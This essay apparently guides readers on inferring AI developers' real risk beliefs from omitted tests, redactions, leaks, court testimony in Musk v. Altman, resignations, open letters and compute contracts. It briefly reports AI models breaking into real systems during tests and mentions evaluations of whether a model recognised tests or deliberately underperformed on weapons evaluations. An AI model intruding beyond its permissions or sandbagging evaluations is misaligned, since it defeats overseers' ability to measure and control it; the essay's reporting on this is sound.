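A report can cover every capability a developer tracks and still omit one it has stopped tracking. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It had published persuasion ratings before, including a "medium" for its o1 model. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The change is weak evidence that OpenAI had found something alarming, because OpenAI explained it publicly and the earlier ratings were unremarkable. But outsiders would no longer see whether the rating rose.

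How suspicious a dropped test is depends on how often developers drop tests for innocent reasons. Suppose a developer drops 10% of tests for innocent reasons, whatever the result, and also drops half of the remaining tests with bad results but none of those with good ones. It will then drop 55% of tests with bad results and 10% of those with good ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.5. A reader who initially put the chance of a bad result at 20% should raise it to 58% after learning that the test was dropped. If the developer dropped 60% of tests for innocent reasons, the ratio would be only about 1.3, and the reader should raise the estimate to 25%.

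One common innocent reason for dropping a test is saturation, which happens when models score so well that the test can no longer tell them apart. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. But if a test measures a dangerous capability, a near-perfect score is itself cause for concern. A developer that retires such a test should report the last score and say what will replace the test.

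Changes can also be so small that most readers miss them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, meaning data containing material the developer would not want the model to learn from. When Anthropic redacts passages from a risk report, it cites the risk of misuse and the need to protect commercial secrets. Either reason might apply to the training data, but both would probably have applied to the earlier disclosures too, so Anthropic should explain what changed.

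Redefining a test can also give readers more information. In September 2026 Google added tracked tiers below its red lines for weapons capabilities and misalignment, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*. Google assesses the tracked tier and the red line separately in the section of its Argon report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders may therefore learn that a model is approaching a red line before it gets there.

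### What developers keep inside

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026), staff used it to write software and generate training data, among other tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

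That explains why customers could not buy Model 2 but not why the public heard about it only in August. The reporting schedule is a likely reason, since Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. A reader who took Anthropic's earlier silence to mean that Mythos 5 was its best model would have been wrong, even though Anthropic had followed its usual practice.

The same report disclosed a failure that Anthropic had not noticed for most of a year. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During those months, Anthropic was the uninformed company in Dye's theory, so its silence was honest even though the filters were off. If it discovered the problem in April,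 it waited about four months to publish it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to, and that he thought slightly better of the company as a result, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". This condition is hard to check. A company that admits to several mistakes earns a reputation for candour, which may make readers less suspicious about what it still leaves out.

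Direct questions can reveal what a report leaves out. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Representative Greg Casar sent it a list of questions. A follow-up letter from his office listed those it had not fully answered, including whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic could not truthfully have done so, because its search had missed a fourth. Its failure to answer probably reflected uncertainty rather than concealment, but the question still identified a real gap in the disclosure.

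Research is harder to track because outsiders don't know which papers to expect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish, including by delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish under the new policies. If the former researchers were right, the missing papers included both good and bad news, and outsiders couldn't tell which was more common just from a drop in the number of papers.

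Wired reported in December 2025 that some former OpenAI staff thought the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions. His reply was about what the company should do in general, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had held back any particular finding.

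### A checklist for missing information

1. Was the test surely run? A statement that the company tested the model, or a law that requires it to, makes silence more informative. A missing assessment of catastrophic risk is worse news now than it was when Grok 4 came out, because California's SB 53 has since taken effect.

2. Did the company publish this before? Readers can compare the contents pages of successive reports. The Argon report, for example, has a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on weapons evaluations. If the next report lacks one, someone should ask why.

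3. Do rivals publish it? For the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers identified 13 AI agents with frontier levels of autonomy and found that only four disclosed any safety evaluations. One more silent agent therefore tells a reader little about that agent in particular. System cards for models are much more common. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 of them, includes recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so a missing card from any of the five would stand out.

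4. Is there an innocent reason, and does it cover everything that is missing? OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Redactions are also less suspicious when an outsider has seen the full text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Security can justify withholding the details of an attack, and trade secrets can justify withholding a training method, but neither is usually a good reason to withhold the overall risk rating.

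## Using leaks, resignations and sworn testimony

Emails disclosed under court order, memos leaked to reporters and researchers' explanations for resigning can contain information that a company did not choose to publish. This material can be better evidence of the company's internal assessment than a press release, because its author was often writing for colleagues rather than for investors or officials.

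Suppose an engineer who thinks a model is safe would say so in a company blog post with probability 0.9, and an engineer who doubts it would still say so with probability 0.8 because the company expects it. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so a reader who was 50% confident that the engineer thinks the model is safe should move to 53% after reading the post. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1 for saying so in a private message to a teammate, the ratio would be 7, and the message should move the reader from 50% to 88%.

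The message deserves that much weight only if it passes four checks:

1. Is it authentic? The wording matters as well as the document, since one missing word can reverse a sentence.
2. Who gains from its release? A litigant, a rival or the company itself may have chosen what to release and when.
3. What did they leave out? The next line of an email may change the meaning of the one they quoted.
4. Was the insider well placed to know? An engineer may know how a model behaved in a test but not why executives delayed its launch.

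Private writing has an audience too. A manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a rival's progress, and an executive whose memos regularly leak may write them with reporters in mind.

### Brockman's diary in Musk v. Altman

Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, left in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He then sued, claiming that Altman, Brockman and others had enriched themselves by abandoning OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. The evidence included private notes Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether OpenAI needed a for-profit company.

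Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on November 6, 2017 that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman wrote in his notes afterwards that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) In the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a legal blog that reproduced the passage, pointed out that other readings were possible, some innocent.

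OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Just after the line about a lie, Brockman had written, "statement must be, right now we have these concerns". In context, he seems to have been working out what he could honestly tell Musk. OpenAI added that the founders never accepted Musk's demand for a commitment, and that Musk and his key staff knew the founders preferred a for-profit. Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

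A line in the same entry that is harder to explain is Brockman's prediction that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He had just written that he couldn't see them converting OpenAI without "a very nasty fight", so he may have been imagining what Musk would say after a future break, but he still thought the accusation would be fair.

Both sides quoted selectively. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The notes of that call show him asking how to turn the non-profit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's post leaves out part of the November 6 entry, marking the cut, and does not discuss a September note, quoted by Fortune, in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

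Copying errors can do as much damage as selective quotation. In OpenAI's text, Brockman wrote that the founders wanted the B-corp but that "it's not super clear how we get there". Tom's Hardware quoted the line as "it's super clear how we get there", which makes Brockman appear to have a plan when he was unsure what to do. Readers can settle such differences by checking the court exhibit.

OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 had described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI did not announce a for-profit arm until March 2019. For the 16 months after Brockman's entry, an outsider who relied on the launch announcement would have been right about OpenAI's legal structure but wrong about what two of its founders wanted.

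### The emails on openness

In the same launch announcement, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, on January 2, 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

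OpenAI made a version of this view public in April 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI did publish a great deal in its early years, so the launch announcement was not false, but nothing in it suggested to potential recruits that at least one founder saw the openness as temporary.

Sutskever's email also suggests that he feared unsafe AI. He favoured secrecy because someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power might use published research to build it. In the September 2017 call notes that OpenAI published, he suggested that the company's mission could be to minimise existential risk "by building friendly AGI", meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. He was probably sincere in the 2016 email, because OpenAI had no product to promote and he was writing to people who already knew him. The email is much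 weaker evidence about what OpenAI's current leaders believe, especially as he has since left.

Here the selection bias instead favors OpenAI, because the company released the email itself in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. A company with thousands of old emails can probably find a few that help its case.

### Murati's testimony about a safety review

In a video deposition shown to the jury on May 6, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. The board was an internal group that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's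 general counsel. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati's testimony is undoubtedly authentic, and she risked a perjury charge if she lied. She could report firsthand what Altman had told her but was in a weaker position to know what the lawyers had concluded, so Kwon's own account or a message from the time would be valuable corroboration.

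Murati's interests are mixed. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and Musk's side wanted the jury to distrust Altman. But she also helped bring Altman back after the board fired him in November 2023. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned, according to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) ("Former OpenAI technology chief recalls Altman's removal"). Someone can believe that a chief executive is sometimes dishonest and still think the company needs him. In the deposition, she described her criticism as "completely management related".

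According to DW, Altman was asked in court whether he had misled people in business. He first replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and when pressed said, "I do not think so."

OpenAI had told the public in April 2023 that it tested every new system rigorously before release. Murati's account does not contradict that, because a company can test a model without sending it to a particular board. Her account also does not show that Altman thought the model was dangerous. He might have wanted to skip the review because he considered GPT-4 Turbo a modest upgrade and the review a waste of time. If Murati is right, the episode is much better evidence of how far to trust Altman's account of OpenAI's procedures than of how he viewed the risks.

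*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, and a former board member testified that OpenAI's push to sell products had compromised its commitment to safety. Campbell worked on the AGI readiness team from 2021 until it was disbanded in 2024. She saw her team's work and closure firsthand, but someone whose team was shut down is also likely to think that the company undervalued it.

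### What the verdict left open

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether Brockman had deceived Musk or whether Altman had lied to Murati. The time limit let them side with OpenAI whatever they thought of Altman, even though Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, had told them that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

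The jury did not see everything either. Before the trial, Musk texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", but the judge excluded the message because it was part of a settlement discussion, according to The Next Web. The message would have helped jurors judge Musk's motives, as did testimony that a consortium led by xAI had tried to buy OpenAI six months after he sued. A trial record contains what lawyers asked for, found useful and could get admitted, which may differ greatly from what an outsider studying AI risk would want.

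### Leaked memos and drafts

Leaks are often more recent than court documents, but readers usually know less about their source. Three leaks from different companies show how much it can matter whether the insider was well placed to know, which is the fourth check.

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The memo argued that open-source developers were catching up quickly and that neither company had a lasting advantage. SemiAnalysis said it had verified the memo but warned that it was one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis later confirmed it was real and said he disagreed with it. The memo was good evidence only that somebody inside Google held this view and felt free to circulate it, though many readers had taken it as Google's internal assessment.

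Altman's memos carry more authority. In November 2025 The Information reported that he had warned staff that Google's recent progress might cause "temporary economic headwinds" for OpenAI. In public, he congratulated Google on its new Gemini 3 model and said it looked great. The two statements are consistent, but he told only staff how Google's progress might affect the business. On December 1 he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, delaying work on advertising and other projects. The delay makes this memo stronger evidence than the first, since a chief executive pretending to worry would have less reason to postpone products. Still, he may have exaggerated the threat to make people work harder, and because he had just seen how quickly his memos reached reporters, he may have expected this one to leak too.

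The third leak, which Fortune reported in March 2026, was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that Anthropic had left among unpublished files anyone could find. The draft described the model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity and warned of the risks. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Because the company wrote the draft for the public, it is weak evidence of what staff said to each other. But it shows that Anthropic had already written the cybersecurity warning almost two weeks before the official announcement on April 7. Readers can also compare a draft with the final text to see which claims the company softened.

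### Planted leaks

A company can leak information on purpose. Readers may then treat the claim as a secret rather than an advertisement, and the company can avoid responsibility if the claim turns out to be wrong. In a 2013 article on leaks from the US government, the law professor David Pozen argued that planted leaks depend on real ones, because people would stop believing leaks if officials authorised all of them.

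Even a moderate chance of planting removes much of a leak's value. Suppose a genuine leak would contain a claim that a model is extraordinary with probability 0.6 if staff believed it and 0.1 if they did not, a ratio of 6. A planted leak would contain it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.75, a ratio of 1.2. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the leak was planted, the combined ratio is

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8

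A reader who began at even odds should then move to about 64%, compared with 86% for a leak that is certainly genuine.

A leak is more suspicious if everything in it flatters the company, it appears just before a launch or funding round, and the company cheerfully confirms it and shows no interest in who was responsible. It is less suspicious if it includes embarrassing or irrelevant material. The leak of Anthropic's Mythos draft seems more likely to have been an accident than a plant, though it was good publicity and some people wondered whether the company had arranged it. The exposed store held nearly 3,000 files, including details of a private retreat for chief executives, and a company that markets itself on security had little to gain from looking careless.

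Some leaks can't be classified because nobody outside the company has seen the document. In November 2023, days after Altman's firing, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board warning of a powerful discovery linked to a project called Q*. Reuters could not review the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Altman later called the reports an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that some of the information was real but doesn't establish that the letter existed. The project and the letter are therefore best treated as separate claims.

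### What Coxon's resignation shows

When a named employee resigns, readers can ask what that person gave up and what they were able to see. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned on September 8, 2026. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his posts accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he probably wasn't trying to promote either.

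Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but weaker evidence of what other people believe. As a pretraining researcher, he worked on the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities, so he was well placed to judge how fast those abilities were improving. He saw less directly how executives weighed the risks. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. Citing his resignation as proof of a hidden safety failure therefore attributes to him a claim he did not make.

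Hubinger and other colleagues who stayed confirmed part of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

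These replies are better evidence than another resignation would be, because people who leave over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay. But Marks's claim about senior staff needs some caution. People tend to overestimate how far powerful colleagues share their views, partly because a tactful executive will stress different concerns to a safety researcher than to a salesperson. Amodei also gave up little by agreeing, since he was about to publish an essay calling for a slowdown and could hardly have publicly dismissed what Coxon said.

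Other resignations give outsiders fewer claims to check. One example is the February 2026 letter from Mrinank Sharma, whose job leading Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team gave him a better view of safety than Coxon had. He wrote that the world was in peril, listed several crises besides AI, and said he hoped to study poetry.

### Counting signatures

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, looks like a better guide to staff opinion because so many people signed it. A launch-day copy (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

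The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing it took little courage. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By contrast, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter earlier in the year urging their own employers not to give in to the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. Signing that letter could annoy a manager, so a signature on it is better evidence of how strongly the signer felt.

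Signatories also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* describes the comments they left on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. Since all of them could accept the letter's text, we can't infer from it which of their views is typical.

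Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes estimates of the share of each workforce that signed, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share that signed | Signatories | Estimated staff, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

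About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, but more may have agreed with it. Some may not have seen it in time, and others may dislike petitions. If only one in five of those who agreed signed, about half of the company agreed.

The gap between companies is uncertain for the same reason. The share of staff who signed is three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Mowshowitz doesn't name Altman among the leading OpenAI signatories. If that difference made Anthropic staff who agreed with the letter twice as likely to sign as OpenAI staff who agreed, then agreement was only about 1.5 times as common at Anthropic. The letter shows that well over a thousand people, many of them senior, expect automated research to bring serious risks. Mowshowitz took it as proof that many employees at the major companies are "terrified", but the wording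 is mild enough that people who were only being prudent could also have signed.

About 24% of the launch-day signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers even though the companies supported the letter, while others may only have wanted to avoid abuse online.

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. Their signatures may reflect financial interest and social pressure as well as confidence in Altman. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his firing had put that deal in doubt. Employees could also see which of their colleagues had signed.

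### When former staff could not speak

The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was weak evidence that they had no concerns. Vox revealed that month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

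Suppose half of the people who leave a company have serious safety concerns, and 30% of those with concerns would speak out if free to do so. A former employee's silence then lowers the chance that they had concerns from 50% to 41%. If a non-disparagement agreement reduces that 30% to 3%, silence lowers the chance only to 49%. Quiet departures from OpenAI under such agreements were therefore weak evidence that its staff were satisfied.

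Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such a provision and his signature. The signature shows that Altman approved the documents, though executives sometimes sign things they have not read. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements later that month. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the judge in Musk's case to let them take part, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, according to Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026) ("Former OpenAI employees accuse Altman of lying").

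Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, mainly in severance agreements. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested shares, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

California's SB 53 now protects employees from retaliation, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not posts on social media. The best-placed insiders may therefore take their concerns to the attorney general, and the public may not learn of them.

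## Comparing words with spending, commitments and lobbying

Even without leaks, outsiders can see much of what a company does, including its contracts and political donations. They can then ask whether a company that believed its own statements would have acted that way. Economists call this method revealed preference, and it works only if companies with different beliefs would act differently.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why their choices differ. In its example, some job applicants would produce work worth 1 to an employer and others work worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a given amount, y, costs the more productive applicants y/2 in money and effort and the others y.

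Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage. A productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only productive applicants get the education, and the same is true for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

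The same test applies to a developer's expensive actions, after subtracting any benefit the developer would get from them even if it didn't hold the belief. For example, a safety team may help a company recruit researchers whether or not its leaders fear their own models.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal. The list comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, who derived it by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next.

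| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after breaking a promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, with no refund | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing to account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, though later conduct can offset them | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

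Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on how credible people found each of four kinds of costly signal. All four improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. The experiments measured what persuades observers, who may still be wrong about the sender.

CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down, so its typology is better for judging promises than for inferring beliefs. A company can sincerely promise to test its models without believing they are dangerous. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

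One of the two AI companies the brief discusses is OpenAI, which published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received the card well, but it did less than it might have to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already made competitors hurry. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to speed up its product reviews.

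Anthropic was the more favourable example. It trained a version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT came out. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. But outsiders can't tell how much revenue that was, and a young company might have delayed its first product for ordinary reasons. The delay also revealed little about what Anthropic would do once it had more to lose. By March 2024 it was presenting Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals' best models.

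Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board, and Axios (2023) reported that the brief was a source of tension between the board and Altman. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that "the jury is still out" on how well corporate signals were working. He noted that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for governments to feel reassured. That power had seemed to constrain Altman, but he returned within days after the board fired him in November 2023.

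A company that sends no costly signal may still be sincere. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* explains that disclosing the information needed to prove an AI system is safe can compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

### Why a confident company might buy cautiously

Computing power is most developers' largest expense, so how much they buy seems a natural test of their forecasts. If executives really expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, why don't they buy as much as they can?

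Suppose a company thinks rapid progress is 70% likely. If it buys heavily, it gains 100 if progress is rapid and loses 300 if it is slow. If it buys modestly, it gains 40 or loses 10. The expected results are:

heavy buying: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

modest buying: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25

The company should buy modestly, even though it thinks rapid progress is more likely than not. Buying heavily is better only if the company puts the chance of rapid progress above about 83%, and buying nothing is best if it puts the chance below 20%. An outsider who sees a modest purchase can therefore infer that the company's estimate lies between 20% and about 83%. This is consistent with a stated belief of 70% but doesn't confirm it.

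Amodei gave a similar explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in an interview Fortune (2026) covered in February. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two in advance. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He said being wrong about the growth rate by a year would also ruin it. So he planned for "hundreds of billions, not trillions", accepting that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers.

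The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, wasn't convinced. Amodei had a hunch that AI equivalent to what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and said he might be off by a year or two. Patel argued that even the slowest version of this forecast justified far more computing power by 2029 than Anthropic seemed to be buying. He thought Amodei's plans would also suit somebody who expected AI to take another ten years to generate trillions of dollars.

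Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year. When Patel objected that these were not Anthropic's figures, Amodei said only that Patel's guesses about Anthropic were too low. He also said he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030.

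Amodei's reasoning is sound and his purchases fit his forecast, but Patel was right that the same purchases would also fit a more cautious forecast. An outsider could not have told from Anthropic's spending in early 2026 whether Amodei really expected a "country of geniuses" within three years.

Amodei had accurately described the risk of buying too little compute. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, which means they roughly tripled in those three months. Amodei blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute". Because Anthropic had so little spare capacity, it probably gave up less revenue than it might seem by restricting Mythos Preview in April.

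### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

Anthropic then bought much more compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to line up suppliers after demand surprised the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

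These obligations meet Spence's test better than a press release does. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must still pay its own bills. A company that privately expected demand to collapse would lose far more by signing such contracts than one that expected demand to grow.

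Spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, the $451.6 billion in contracts comes to about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, so its revenue would have to rise by a little under 60% to cover the average annual bill, not counting staff costs. An executive who expected AI to be no more than very popular business software could believe in that much growth. The contracts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't expect a slump, but much weaker evidence that they expect superhuman AI.

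The headline sums also overstate what Anthropic could lose. InterCapital puts Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing clusters at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, during which Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion.

Other companies sometimes carry part of the risk, which makes a contract weaker evidence of the developer's confidence. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Roughly $35 billion of it was for Google's AI chips, and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to support much of that financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying. Suppose suppliers and lenders in the earlier example absorbed two-thirds of the loss from heavy buying, reducing the company's loss from 300 to 100. Heavy buying would then make sense for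 any company that put the chance of rapid progress above 60%, instead of 83%.

Owning equipment is different because nobody else has to share the loss. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes the largest purchase of power generation equipment by an AI company. The purchase looks like a sunk cost, though Anthropic could probably resell the generators while other developers are short of electricity. It is also less than 0.4% of the company's total obligations.

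Meta can risk overspending on AI because its advertising business would survive the loss. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Meta might spend more aggressively than Anthropic even if Zuckerberg and Amodei had the same forecast, so comparing the two companies' budgets is a poor way to tell which chief executive is more confident.

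Announced totals can change too. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half. The difference is still a reason to look for a binding contract before treating an announcement as evidence.

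None of this spending shows whether a company thinks AI is safe. A company that expects powerful AI will want computing power whether it welcomes the technology or fears it but would rather build it than leave it to a rival.

### Safety staff and computing power

Spending on safety research is more relevant to a developer's beliefs about danger. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work. Delivering on the pledge would have been a good signal that OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously. It would have used chips that could have gone to products, and leaders who did not value the research would have got only publicity in return.

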